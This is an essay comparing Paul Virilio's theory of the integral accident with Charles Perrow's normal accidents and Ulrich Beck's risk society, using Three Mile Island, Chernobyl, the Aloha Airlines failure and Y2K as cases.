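# Paul Virilio's integral accident compared with Charles Perrow's normal accidents and Ulrich Beck's risk society

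## Virilio's theory of the accident, and the two theories it is compared with

In the mid-1980s, three writers argued that modern technology produces catastrophe in the ordinary course of things: Paul Virilio, a French urbanist and teacher of architecture, in *Pure War* (1983); Charles Perrow, an American sociologist of organisations, in *Normal Accidents* (1984); and Ulrich Beck, a German sociologist, in *Risk Society* (1986). Perrow claims that in certain complicated, fast-reacting systems, such as nuclear power stations, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw, however careful the staff. Beck claims that the politics of industrial societies has become less about distributing wealth than about dangers that their own industry and science create. Virilio's claim is broader than either and less like social science. He holds that inventing a thing also means inventing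 the way it fails, and that as technology gets faster, the failures grow until one of them could strike the whole world.

Virilio, the son of an Italian communist and a Breton mother, was a boy in Nantes during the Second World War, when the Germans occupied the town and the Allies bombed it. In *Paul Virilio*, an interview for *Vice*, he told Dumoucel that his family lay out in the fields during raids because people in the cellars drowned when the water pipes burst. He told Armitage (1999), in *From Modernism to Hypermodernism and Beyond*, that the war had been his university. He became a Christian at 18, painted, spent years photographing the German bunkers on the Atlantic coast, and from 1968 taught at the École Spéciale d'Architecture in Paris. He died in September 2018. Wark points out in *How Philosopher Paul Virilio (1932–2018) Spoke to an Age of Acceleration* that English readers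 first met him through *Pure War*, which Sylvère Lotringer, the founder of the publisher Semiotext(e), put together from his interviews with Virilio. The book is therefore a record of conversation, most of it from 1982, and it moves quickly and contains little argument.

By then Virilio was already writing about speed. In *Speed and Politics* (1977) he named its study dromology, from the Greek *dromos*, a race or running-course. He argues that speed is a form of power, as money is. Cavalry, navies and railways gave command to whoever had them, and in every society the fast means of travel belong to the people at the top. He divides the history of speed at about 1900. Before then, acceleration mostly meant moving goods and soldiers, and each gain was relative, as when trains proved faster than horses. Since then it has mostly meant sending information by electromagnetic waves, which travel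 at the speed of light, the fastest speed possible. Virilio calls this absolute speed, and his later theory of the accident depends on it.

### Substance and accident

Aristotle distinguished a thing's substance, what it is, from its accidents, which it can gain or lose while remaining the same thing. He ranked substance first, and held that accidents were contingent and that there could be no science of them. In *Pure War*, Virilio reverses this ranking, arguing that the accident is becoming necessary and the substance contingent.

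In *The Museum of Accidents*, an essay published in the French magazine *Art Press* in April 1986, Virilio argued that if a machine's failures belong to it as much as its working does, they are evidence of what the machine is. His example was the space shuttle Challenger, which had exploded on live television that January. NASA had joined a sophisticated new craft to an enormous tank of liquid hydrogen and two boosters that he thought not very different from wartime V2 rockets. The real accident, he wrote, was that it had lifted off at all. Weapons also illustrate the point, though their destruction is intended. A shell is made to destroy, and engineers treat the shell itself as weight to be reduced.

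The reversal depends on an ambiguity in the word "accident". The philosopher Yuk Hui notes in *Algorithmic Catastrophe* that the word in Aristotle means both a property of a substance and a chance event, and that Virilio finds the two fully merged in the technological catastrophe. The distinction still matters, because being able to sink is a property of every ship, but nothing in the nature of ships makes it necessary that a particular ship sinks tonight. Virilio's claim that the accident has become necessary is true if it means that the possibility of an accident is always present, but it has so far not been proved that the accident itself must happen.

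Virilio calls the failure that comes with each invention its specific accident. "Every technology produces, provokes, programs a specific accident," he says in *Pure War*. His examples are the derailment for the railway, the crash for the aeroplane, and the pile-up of three hundred cars in five minutes for the motorway. Zachary Loeb, in Real Life's *Inventing the Shipwreck*, reads him as saying that some planes will crash, not that all of them will. Virilio asked people to think about the object and its accident together, but he did not want to give up the machines and expected no return to the Stone Age. He later extended the idea to stoppages. He told Dumoucel that a jet engine is a marvel, but birds or volcanic ash can disable it, so whoever invents the very fast plane also invents the plane that cannot fly.

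This is close to a truism, as Virilio himself said. He thought that having to repeat something so obvious showed how far the propaganda of progress had gone.

### From the shipwreck to the integral accident

In Virilio's theory, speed and power make accidents larger. According to Zapata Clavería (2018), in *Miedo y riesgo tecnológico en el catastrofismo filosófico*, Virilio argues from the record that disaster will come even in fields where experts still dispute the danger, because every technical system so far has brought its own kind of accident, and more powerful systems have destroyed more. According to *Radical Philosophy*'s obituary, *Paul Virilio, 1932–2018*, catastrophes result from technical success, and the better an invention performs, the worse its catastrophe.

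This is plausible as a claim about size, since a crashing airliner kills more people than an overturned coach. But Virilio's own examples count against it as a claim about frequency. Featherstone, in *Speed and Violence*, quotes him on how railway engineers responded when accidents multiplied. Virilio says they met in Brussels in 1880 and invented the block system, which keeps trains apart by admitting one at a time to each stretch of track, and that the sinking of the Titanic likewise led to the SOS call. He has the history wrong in both cases, since British railways were using the block system by the 1850s and ships already used the SOS signal, which the Titanic itself sent. But people do learn from such accidents how to have fewer of them.

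Virilio developed the idea of the integral accident after that of the specific accident. In the 1986 essay, he writes only of the "specialized accidents" that each period of technology brings. By 1995 he was warning of a larger "generalized accident" that nobody had yet seen and that stock market collapses only faintly prefigured, as Douglas Kellner quotes him in *Virilio, War, and Technology*. Oliveira and Virilio (1996), in *The Silence of the Lambs*, discuss an accident that would happen to the whole world at the same moment. Virilio gives his fullest account in the interview with Armitage, recorded in November 1997. He says that ships, trains and planes move at relative speeds, so their wrecks happen in particular places, but that once people use the absolute speed of electromagnetic waves, an event in one place might destroy everything. His examples are a stock market collapse, a computer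 virus, the leak at Chernobyl and the fallout from a nuclear war. In *The Information Bomb* (1998) he compares the internet to the Titanic with its iceberg still ahead, and in *The Original Accident* (2005) he urges people to identify the disasters peculiar to new technologies as quickly as possible.

"Integral" has two meanings in these texts, and Virilio shifts between them. In one, the accident happens everywhere at once. In the other, one disaster sets off many more in a chain reaction. He told Armitage that the integral accident is "the one that integrates all others", and told Dumoucel that he chose the word because such accidents trigger further ones. The chain may run across very different technologies. In *Crepuscular Dawn* (2002), another book with Lotringer, he describes an atomic, an information and a genetic "bomb" that are together leading to one total accident. Cubitt (2020),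 in *Virilio and Total Thought*, interprets this notion of integration as a wish for critical thought that is itself total, in which the train wreck and the three bombs only seem separate.

Real events can fit one of the two meanings without the other. On 4 October 2021 a faulty change to Facebook's routers cut off its services for about six hours. The outage was simultaneous worldwide and serious for people who depended on the platform, but it set off no chain of disasters. The Asian financial crisis of 1997, which Virilio called "almost an integral accident", was a chain, but it was not simultaneous, since it took months to spread from Thailand to South Korea. Virilio blamed automated trading programmes. Economists more often blame fixed exchange rates and short-term foreign debt, which have little to do with the speed of electronic communication.

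Virilio was not consistent about the atomic bomb either. In 1997 he said that nuclear deterrence had reached the scale of the integral accident because it threatened to destroy the whole world. In *The Kosovo War Took Place In Orbital Space*, another conversation with Armitage held after NATO's air war of 1999, he said that the atomic bomb had produced only a specific accident, while the information bomb produced the integral one.

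### Does the worldwide accident follow from the shipwreck?

The premise that every technology has its own accident partly supports Virilio's idea of the integral accident. If a technology spans the planet, its accident may span the planet too, as the Facebook outage did on a small scale. It is harder to show that accidents will spread in a chain reaction. Every invention can have an accident without all inventions sharing one, just as everyone has a mother but not the same mother. Virilio also needs the premise that systems are connected in such a way that the failure of one brings down the next, which the history of shipwrecks cannot establish.

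A signal travelling at the speed of light spreads harm at that speed only where machines act on it without waiting for a person. Telegraph signals were already crossing oceans almost instantly in the nineteenth century, but usually a person at the far end read the message and decided what to do. Virilio partly makes this point. In the 1997 interview he points to programmed trading, which detects any trend in prices and immediately strengthens it, and he liked to say that interactivity is to information what radioactivity is to matter. This is the better version of his argument, and it depends more on how tightly the parts of a system are linked, which is Perrow's subject, than on speed.

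Virilio also moves from saying that the integral accident may happen to saying that it will. When he explains the idea to Armitage, he carefully describes it as a possibility. Elsewhere in the same conversation, he forecasts that a generalised accident will arise from the sum of the sciences and technologies and will end modernity. He seems to connect the two claims through a maxim he admired from the French revolutionary Saint-Just, that a people who can be oppressed are already oppressed. Virilio concludes from it that the possibility is already the reality. This is reasonable for power, because people who know they could be punished behave accordingly, but it does not carry over to accidents, because the fact that a reactor could melt down does not mean that it has.

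Railway engineers could learn from collisions because each one was local, and the people who studied it lived on to run more trains. An accident that struck everyone might leave nobody able to learn from it, so the argument implies that people would have to learn before it happened. Virilio's remedy is an attempt to do this.

### The Museum of Accidents

Virilio's proposal to exhibit accidents dates from the same time as his idea of the specific accident. In *Pure War* he suggests that science museums, which had shown machines since the nineteenth century, should also give the accident a place of its own. The 1986 essay takes up the idea in response to the new science museum at La Villette in Paris, where he saw only successes on display. His model is the simulator, which engineers use to expose an accident "in order not to be exposed to it". He also saw simulation as an answer to Aristotle's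 claim that there could be no science of accidents. He wanted visitors to watch things as they broke, through high-speed filming and computer images, and so get used to the unexpected. He thought a hall of blackened wreckage would only feed morbid curiosity.

At the end of the essay, Virilio recalls seeing on the television news a tower block near Paris collapse into 70,000 tons of rubble in eight seconds. He concludes that television is already the museum of accidents. In a later interview, *Cyberwar, God And Television*, he insisted that this was more than a metaphor.

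Virilio nevertheless created a museum of accidents. The exhibition *Ce qui arrive* ("what happens") ran at the Fondation Cartier in Paris from 29 November 2002 to 30 March 2003, with Leanne Sacramone as curator. It brought together hundreds of photographs, films, webcam feeds and video installations on subjects including the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Oklahoma City bombing, air crashes, earthquakes and the planned demolition of tower blocks. The catalogue appeared in English as *Unknown Quantity* (2003). Virilio's text for it, *The Museum of Accidents* (reprinted 2006), has the same title as his 1986 essay, but by now he has turned against television. He argues that the endless repetition of disasters on the news blinds viewers and synchronises their emotions across whole continents. He asks for a "laboratory of cataclysms" to prevent an integral accident.

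A gallery full of disaster pictures could be doing what Virilio accuses television of doing. Zapata Clavería raises this objection and defends him, arguing that moving the catastrophe from the news to a place for reflection is meant to replace panic with calm analysis. It may do so for some visitors. But the exhibition was much less like a laboratory than the 1986 plan was. Engineers learn from a simulator because they can change the conditions and run the failure again, which nobody can do with a photograph. The exhibition also included earthquakes, which are not the specific accident of any invention.

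### Kellner's objection

The best-known criticism of Virilio's view of technology appeared in the same journal issue as the Armitage interview. Kellner, a critical theorist, admires Virilio's work on war but argues that he took military technology as his model and applied it unchanged to computers and the internet, so he could see only domination and loss. In Kellner's view, Virilio never set out a theory of technology, ignored the role of capital, and missed the struggle between corporations, governments and ordinary users over what the new machines would be used for. Kellner thought that the internet was opening public debate to people whom the big broadcasters had shut out, and that Virilio's books did not allow for this.

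Virilio had already answered the charge of gloom, though not Kellner's essay, in *Politics of the Very Worst* (1996), a book of conversations with Philippe Petit. "I paint a dark picture because few are willing to do it," he said (quoted in Loeb). He argued that most intellectuals had become advertisers for technology, so somebody had to show its hidden side. He made a milder version of this case to Armitage, calling himself an art critic of technology and an Apple fan, and criticizing Bill Gates's propaganda rather than the internet itself.

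Kellner grants that this justifies a good deal of the negativity, but it justifies only the choice of subject. A critic may fairly study accidents and leave the benefits of technology to others, but he still has to be right about the accidents. Virilio's argument is weak where it moves from the local accident to the worldwide one and from "may" to "will", and being unfashionable doesn't make those steps any stronger. The reply also doesn't address Kellner's point about who controls the machines. And "few" was a doubtful word in 1996, when Perrow's and Beck's books had been in print for a decade or more. The notes to Virilio's two museum texts cite neither of them.

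## Three Mile Island and Perrow's tightly coupled systems

Perrow studied how one failure leads to another, which Virilio said little about. Perrow came to the subject through the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. He had spent years studying power in organisations when, in 1979, he took on a position paper about the accident. As Perrow (2012) recalls in *Getting to Catastrophe*, he quickly decided that something other than power was at work there.

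### The accident

Three Mile Island was a nuclear power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor in its second unit heated water in a closed loop of pipes, and this water passed its heat to a separate loop, where steam drove a turbine. According to TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, a transcript of the presidential commission's account, the pumps feeding the steam loop stopped at 36 seconds past four in the morning on 28 March 1979. The probable cause was water that had leaked into the compressed-air lines controlling some filter valves. Such leaks had happened at least twice before.

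The water around the reactor had nothing to carry off its heat, so it grew hotter and expanded. A relief valve opened to let out the pressure, and after eight seconds the reactor shut itself down, both as the designers intended. But the fuel in a reactor goes on giving off heat after the nuclear reaction stops, at first about 6 per cent of the usual amount, so the core still needed cooling. Three emergency pumps started, but their water never arrived because a valve on each of the two emergency lines was shut. Each valve had a warning light, but a maintenance tag hid one, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other.

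The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for two hours and 22 minutes. A light in the control room showed only that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed.

Two minutes into the accident, another set of pumps automatically began forcing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. If the operators had left these pumps running, the accident would have been minor. But the plant had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel. The operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure in the loop, and that level was rising. They had learned in training never to let the loop fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control. So about two and a half minutes later, Edward Frederick shut down one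 pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Soon water was boiling in the reactor, and the steam pushed more water up into the pressurizer, so its level kept rising while the reactor emptied.

There were other clues, but the operators could explain them away. The drainpipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, and a reading of 200°F was supposed to mean the valve was open. But a valve there had been leaking slightly for some time, and the pipe always ran hot. More than a hundred alarms went off within minutes, and Craig Faust, another operator, later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. Somebody finally closed a backup valve at 6:22. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core was above the water, and over half of it eventually melted. Very little radiation escaped. NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, from the US nuclear regulator, puts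 the average dose to the two million people nearby at about a sixth of a chest X-ray.

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow wrote in his 1984 book that "the system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019). In his 2001 encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, he counts four failures at Three Mile Island. Three of them had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any of the four alone. He distinguishes this kind of accident from the much more common component failure accident, in which one part breaks and the damage spreads along a predictable path. In a normal accident, two or more failures, often small ones, interact in a way that neither the designers nor the operators foresaw. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, though he thinks they are rare.

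Perrow uses two variables to identify which systems are prone to normal accidents. One is how the parts interact. On an assembly line the interactions are linear, so a breakdown in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with one near the end. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has complex interactions, because trouble can spread between stages that seem unrelated. Complex systems have parts that sit close together or share a supply, many feedback loops, and operators who have to work from indirect information, as those at Three Mile Island did with the pressurizer gauge.

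The other variable is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, the steps follow quickly in a fixed order, there is only one way to do the job, and there are few spare supplies, equipment or staff. Designers must therefore build in the safeguards beforehand. In a loosely coupled system, people can wait, change the order or improvise with whatever is at hand, but reactor operators cannot delay cooling a hot core.

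Perrow combines the two variables in a chart with four cells:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear power station |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing | University |

Normal accidents happen in systems like nuclear power stations, where failures combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone has worked out what they are. A dam failure may also be impossible to stop, but everyone can understand what is happening. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but someone can stand in for an absent teacher, and a dean can reverse a bad decision.

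These systems also need both central control and local discretion, and Perrow doubts that an organisation can provide both at once. Tight coupling requires central control because the response must be immediate and only people at the top can see the state of the whole system. But because the systems are complex, the people closest to the equipment also need discretion, since they are most likely to make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Perrow found that managers usually chose centralisation, and he saw no solution short of a massive and inefficient redesign.

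Adding more safety devices reduces the risk of an accident less than one might expect. To use invented numbers, if a plant has two safety devices that each fail once in every 1,000 times they are needed, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times. If a shared cause, such as a botched maintenance job, also disables both devices once in 10,000 times, the chance of joint failure rises to about 101 in a million, roughly 100 times higher. A third device exposed to the same cause would barely lower it. Three Mile Island may have had a failure of this kind, because maintenance staff had shut both emergency valves in the same test two days earlier and perhaps never reopened them. Engineers can calculate the effect of a shared cause once they know about it, but Perrow worries about causes nobody has thought of, and every extra safeguard adds parts that can interact.

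In the 1984 book, Perrow weighed each technology's potential for catastrophe against what would be lost without it. He proposed abandoning nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restricting DNA research and some marine transport, and keeping but improving chemical plants, aircraft, dams and mines. He could not have drawn this list from the chart alone, since it puts chemical plants and aircraft in the same cell as nuclear power stations. In 2001 he conceded that people might eventually find ways to make nuclear plants highly reliable, but in 2012, after the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, he repeated that the existing plants should be abandoned.

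### Perrow and Virilio

Virilio and Perrow both treat accidents as built into technology, and sociologists have drawn on them together. In *Accidentology*, Matthewman (2012) takes the title word from Virilio and the definition of an accident from Perrow. But most of Virilio's examples are not normal accidents in Perrow's sense. A derailment, for example, usually starts with a single failure, and better track or maintenance can prevent it. Perrow's theory can, at least in principle, be used to identify which inventions to worry about, but Virilio's cannot, because it attaches a specific accident to every invention.

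Virilio and Perrow also disagree about progress. Virilio holds that the better a machine performs, the worse its accident. Perrow points out that the jet engine is simpler in its interactions than the piston engine it replaced, and that air traffic control became more loosely coupled once controllers could keep aircraft in separate lanes. He thinks most systems that start out complex and tightly coupled become less so over time. He agrees that risky systems are growing in number and size, but he blames competition, privatisation and weak regulation, which push firms to run their plants hotter and faster. His account therefore includes the role of capital, which Kellner complained was missing from Virilio's account of technology.

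The largest difference is scale. Perrow analyses the plant or the organisation, and he thinks a catastrophe is hard to bring about even there. At Bhopal in India in 1984, gas from a Union Carbide chemical plant killed thousands of people. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad. None was, because a disaster on that scale also needs the right wind, people living close by, and no warning. This is good reason to distrust Virilio's step from "may" to "will". Virilio's integral accident also requires tight coupling between systems across the planet, and Perrow's theory gives no reason to assume that such coupling exists.

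### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s, Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that had run hazardous technology for years with almost no accidents. They called these high reliability organisations, and their cases were aircraft carriers, US air traffic control and electricity grids. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, they were interested in groups that might not get another trial after their first error. Virilio's integral accident would put everybody in that position. The researchers found people who worried constantly about small failures, knew their equipment thoroughly and checked each other's work. They also thought they had found a way round Perrow's problem of command, because a carrier has a strict naval hierarchy but still lets the lowest-ranking sailor on deck abort a landing.

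Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both theories from a safety engineering standpoint. They point out that the sailor may decide in only one direction, towards a state that is almost always safe, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island used their discretion to turn a safety system down without the information to know that this was dangerous. They also note that the Berkeley group chose organisations for their good records, so its studies cannot show that the practices it observed produced those records. The carriers were also at peace and could cancel flights in bad weather, while a chemical company that cancelled production whenever conditions looked risky would soon go out of business.

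In support of normal accident theory, Perrow reports that the political scientist Scott Sagan used both theories to examine accidents and near misses in the American nuclear forces, and found high reliability theory inadequate. But as Leveson and colleagues observe, a long list of near misses with no accidental detonation may reflect either good luck or good defenses against accidents. More such examples therefore will not settle the dispute.

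Their main charge against Perrow is that accident rates do not fit his chart. Aircraft and nuclear weapons are in the dangerous cell but have very good safety records, while mining is fairly low on the chart and has killed a great many people. They also cite chemical plants and refineries as dangerous forms of manufacturing, which they say Perrow rates as safe, but he puts chemical plants in the dangerous cell. Mining is a weak counterexample as well, because the chart covers only normal accidents and Perrow says that mines mostly have component failures. The safety record of aircraft is harder to explain away. A fair test would count only normal accidents, but these are so few and so disputed that the count would settle little.

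The criticism of Perrow's categories is stronger. He gives a whole industry one position on the chart, although engineers can design two plants of the same kind very differently. Spacecraft designers, for example, choose loose coupling, yet he classes space missions as tightly coupled. His definitions are imprecise enough that even sympathetic readers apply them differently. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, calls the assembly line tightly coupled because one stoppage halts all of it, while Perrow classes it as loosely coupled. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred some positions from how often the systems had accidents, which would make the argument circular. He said that a proper test would need more precise concepts and systems he had not already examined.

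Leveson and her co-authors accept that complexity and coupling matter, and that extra safety devices can do harm. They deny that this makes accidents inevitable, because engineers can also replace a hazardous material, remove needless complexity or separate the parts. Perrow himself recommended such redesign. The two sides disagree mostly about how often it is practical, and Perrow's remarks about jet engines and air traffic control give engineers reason to be more hopeful than he was.

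### Was Three Mile Island a normal accident?

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear plant whose reactor, like Three Mile Island's, came from Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also saw the pressurizer level rise and interfered with the emergency water. They were lucky, because the plant was running at 9 per cent power and someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. More than a year before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in a memo that the same event at full power could well uncover the core. Neither the company nor the regulator told the other plants what their operators should do. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), in which Congress's auditors reviewed eight investigations, adds that the regulator had known about many of the deficiencies for some time.

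Three Mile Island does not seem to fit Perrow's own definition of a normal accident. In 2012 he defined it as one in which everyone "tries very hard to play safe" and the system fails anyway. Yet in 2001 he had written that people at all levels of the company running the plant did not appear to have tried very hard. He was more alarmed by the possibility that an accident would eventually have happened even if they had. He may be right, but Three Mile Island is not evidence for this, because the people running it were apparently careless.

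Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, argue that no evidence could refute the theory, because a clean record never rules out a future normal accident and because whether an accident counts as normal depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. Three Mile Island shows the boundary problem. The accident looks normal if the system is only the control room, where the operators faced a combination of events they had never met in the plant or in training. It looks less normal if the system includes the manufacturer and the regulator, because someone inside it had already described the danger in writing. The objection about clean records is less damaging, since it applies to any claim that something will happen eventually, and Perrow could answer it by predicting a rate of accidents. Silvast and Kelman would still teach the theory because,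 even if it is a truism, they say society does not act as though it were true.

In 1984 Perrow predicted a major nuclear disaster within a decade, and Chernobyl followed two years later. But he did not regard Chernobyl, Bhopal, the Challenger explosion, the Exxon Valdez oil spill or Fukushima as normal accidents. He blamed them on large, avoidable mistakes, mostly by management. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) claimed that the disasters of the 1980s had borne out his warnings perfectly, but Perrow himself did not claim that much.

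The title of *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Le Coze, 2015) fits this record well. Le Coze thinks that catastrophes have kept the message of *Normal Accidents* compelling, but that the book's technological determinism is too narrow to account for their social side. He also finds a second, more valuable message in the book. Much of Perrow's later writing is about the social side of accidents: managers under pressure to produce, investigators who blame operators because retraining them is easier than rebuilding the plant, and insurers who can neglect inspections because they earn more by investing the premiums. These explanations don't depend on the chart, and they account for many more accidents than it does.

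### Accidents that come from mistaken knowledge

Downer defends Perrow's claim that some accidents are unavoidable and adds another kind. In April 1988 an eighteen-foot strip of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and a flight attendant died. Boeing had designed the skin so that a tear would stop at a single small panel, or at worst at 40 inches, and had tested a section of fuselage through 150,000 pressure cycles without a major crack. But the test section was new, properly bonded and dry, while the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, badly bonded and regularly exposed to salty air. Tiny cracks along a row of its rivets joined into one long crack. Because a single structure failed, this was not a normal accident. Downer calls it an epistemic accident, which happens because engineers held a belief that was reasonable at the time but turned out to be false.

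Downer expects epistemic accidents to be most common in highly innovative systems and to recur until somebody finds the mistaken belief, which makes them worth studying. He argues that normal accidents are chance combinations that will probably never happen again, and that they teach engineers almost nothing new. Three Mile Island does not fit this. Something very similar had already happened at Davis-Besse, and after Three Mile Island the regulator changed operator training, control-room instruments and plant inspections. Downer may be right about normal accidents as an ideal type, but if so, Three Mile Island is a poor choice as the standard example.

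The epistemic accident is closer than Perrow's normal accident to what Virilio meant by the specific accident, because it arrives with a new technology and nobody can fully describe it beforehand. It also supports Virilio's wish to study failures, but only if somebody can recover the wreckage, a condition he tended to overlook. Downer argues that if the Aloha aircraft had disappeared into the Pacific, others would have failed in the same way.

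### The year 2000

Perrow came nearest to Virilio's worldwide accident in the new edition of *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999), where he considered the Year 2000 problem the "quintessential 'Normal Accident'" of the time. Many computer programs stored the year as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might treat the date as 1900. According to MIT Technology Review, he thought breakdowns and social chaos would support his view that critical systems were too computerised and too closely linked. A quiet New Year would mean either that the systems were less interdependent than people had thought or that the preparations had worked.

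The New Year brought only a few glitches. The preparations surely prevented some failures, but countries that had done much less, such as Italy and Russia, also had little trouble. This suggests that the links between systems were looser than Perrow had feared. It is weaker evidence against his theory, because Y2K was an odd example of a normal accident. Programmers had known about the problem for years, it was one fault repeated in many machines, and everyone knew the date. Beforehand it looked much more like Virilio's integral accident, but the failures that occurred did not spread.

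## Chernobyl and Beck's risk society

Unlike the Year 2000 problem, the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 spread across a continent, but through fallout carried by the wind rather than through a chain of connected machines. Beck was then about to publish *Risk Society*, which argued that modern industry was producing dangers of this kind.

### The accident and the book

On the night of 25 April, staff at Chernobyl, a Soviet nuclear power station in Ukraine, were preparing to test a safety measure at the fourth reactor. If the plant lost its outside power, the emergency generators would need about a minute to start, and the engineers wanted to know whether the slowing turbine could drive the cooling pumps until then. The test ran about ten hours late because the grid needed the electricity, so it fell to a night shift that had not prepared for it. The reactor's power then dropped far below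 the planned level. To raise it, the operators pulled out nearly all the control rods, which hold back the nuclear reaction. They had also switched off several safety systems.

This type of reactor was unstable at low power because the reaction sped up as the cooling water turned to steam. At 1:23 in the morning an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the control rods started to go back in, but their graphite tips at first made the reaction faster. The reactor exploded and burned for about ten days. The Soviet government said nothing in public until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had found radioactive dust on their shoes. Hohenemser and Renn (1988) put the immediate deaths at 31 and the number of people exposed to some fallout at nearly 400 million. They called the accident the largest uncontrolled experiment in how people perceive and manage risk.

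Perrow did not count Chernobyl as a normal accident, but it illustrates his warning about safety measures. The publisher's summary of *Normal Accidents* uses the test as its example of a precaution that helped to cause a disaster. The rods are an even better example, since they were the reactor's main means of shutting down. As at Three Mile Island, somebody already knew about the danger before the accident. Engineers had noticed the rods' fault in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, but the designers had not corrected it.

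*Revisiting Risk Society* (2011) notes that Beck had conceived his book a few years earlier. According to Metzler's *Demokratisierung des Risikos?* (2010), Beck added a second preface shortly before printing. The preface listed the world wars, Auschwitz, Nagasaki, Harrisburg (Three Mile Island) and Bhopal, and ended the series with Chernobyl.

### Dangers that only instruments can detect

Beck begins *Risk Society* (1992, English edition) by arguing that industry produces toxins, pollutants and radioactivity along with wealth. For a long time politics was mostly about who got the wealth, but once a country has largely overcome hunger, its people argue more about who has to live with the hazards. Beck thought this change had begun in West Germany by the early 1970s and was still incomplete. He acknowledged that pollution was not new, repeating a report that sailors who fell into the Thames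 in the early nineteenth century choked on its fumes before they could drown. But he attributed that older filth to too little sanitation, and the new dangers to too much production.

Areosa, a Portuguese sociologist, points out that nobody knows whether the world is riskier than it used to be, and that people in the West live longer and healthier lives than their ancestors. This is a good reply to the claim that industry did more harm than good. It is a weaker reply to Beck, because he is mainly concerned with harm that has not happened yet, and life expectancy can keep rising until a catastrophe happens.

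The new dangers are also hard to perceive. Beck (1987), in *Die Entmündigung der Sinne* ("the disempowerment of the senses"), argued that West Germans would have noticed nothing of Chernobyl if the weather services had failed, the media had kept quiet and the experts had not quarrelled. The lettuce was as green and crisp as ever, but it had become worthless to its owner. Marx had written about who owned the means of production, and Beck wrote that citizens had lost their private control over the means of perception. He called this an "anthropological shock". He argued that people think of their lives as their own because they can judge their surroundings for themselves, and after Chernobyl they could not.

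The book is less consistent about this than the essay. Times Higher Education's *Only safe in a lover's arms* quotes Beck's statement that "the invisible hazards are becoming visible" and treats Chernobyl as confirming his thesis. The statement is true of dying forests, because people can see bare trees, but not of fallout.

When people cannot detect a danger themselves, those who measure it and set the limits have great power over them. In May 1986 West Germany's radiation commission recommended a limit of 500 becquerels of radioactive iodine per litre of milk, but the state of Hesse set its limit at 20, so the same milk could be acceptable in one state and unacceptable in the next. Beck warned that governments might respond by agreeing on a single limit, which would hide the experts' ignorance without reducing it, or by raising the limit until the contamination counted as normal.

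Still, Beck exaggerated how helpless people were. In their introduction to the English edition, Scott Lash and Brian Wynne describe the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, where rain had brought down radioactive caesium from Chernobyl. The contamination lasted much longer than scientists had predicted, and many farmers began to suspect that some of it came from the nuclear plant at nearby Sellafield. They needed scientists to find the caesium, but they could see for themselves that the predictions had been wrong. Many of them did not speak openly because they had relatives and friends working at Sellafield.

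Fallout also crosses borders. Beck wrote that the cloud drifted over frontiers that two military blocs guarded with armies of millions. He argued that poverty and violence had always left some people unaffected, but nuclear danger meant "the end of the 'others'". In *Ein strategisch inszenierter Irrtum*, an interview with Süddeutsche Zeitung after Fukushima, he recalled that the Bavarian politician Franz Josef Strauss had dismissed Chernobyl as a "communist" catastrophe. Strauss had a point about the reactor, which lacked the kind of containment building that had kept most of the radiation in at Three Mile Island. But the Fukushima reactors followed an American design and stood in a country famous for its engineering, so the West had no good reason to think itself safe.

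### Calculation and insurance

Engineers usually assess a danger by how likely an accident is and how much damage it would do. Beck objects that no probability is small enough "when one accident means annihilation". Taken literally, this would rule out anything with the slightest chance of ending the world, and it doesn't apply to Chernobyl, which was terrible but nowhere near annihilation. The objection works better against the habit of treating a small probability as zero. In the 1987 essay, Beck says people had confused probable safety with real safety.

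Repeated accidents can refute the experts' estimates, contrary to Beck's claim that these would remain true even if three or four more power stations blew up. Suppose experts estimate that a reactor will have a serious accident once in 100,000 years of operation. The world had roughly 400 reactors, which together run for 4,000 reactor-years in a decade, so the estimate implies an average of 0.04 accidents per decade. If accidents are independent, the chance of three or more in one decade is about one in 100,000. After three such accidents, it would be far more reasonable to reject the estimate than to attribute them to chance. Beck is right only that a single accident is seldom enough to refute an estimate.

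Insurers depend on such estimates to set their premiums, and Beck concludes that nuclear power stations are "not privately insured or insurable", which is not literally true either. Private insurers have covered American reactors since the 1950s, and they paid out about $70 million after Three Mile Island. But they would cover only a small part of the worst case. In 1957 they offered $60 million per plant, and Congress had to promise another $500 million and rule out claims above the total before companies would build. The public therefore carried most of the risk of a very large accident, either as taxpayers or as victims without compensation, which is the point that matters for Beck's argument and the one he should have made.

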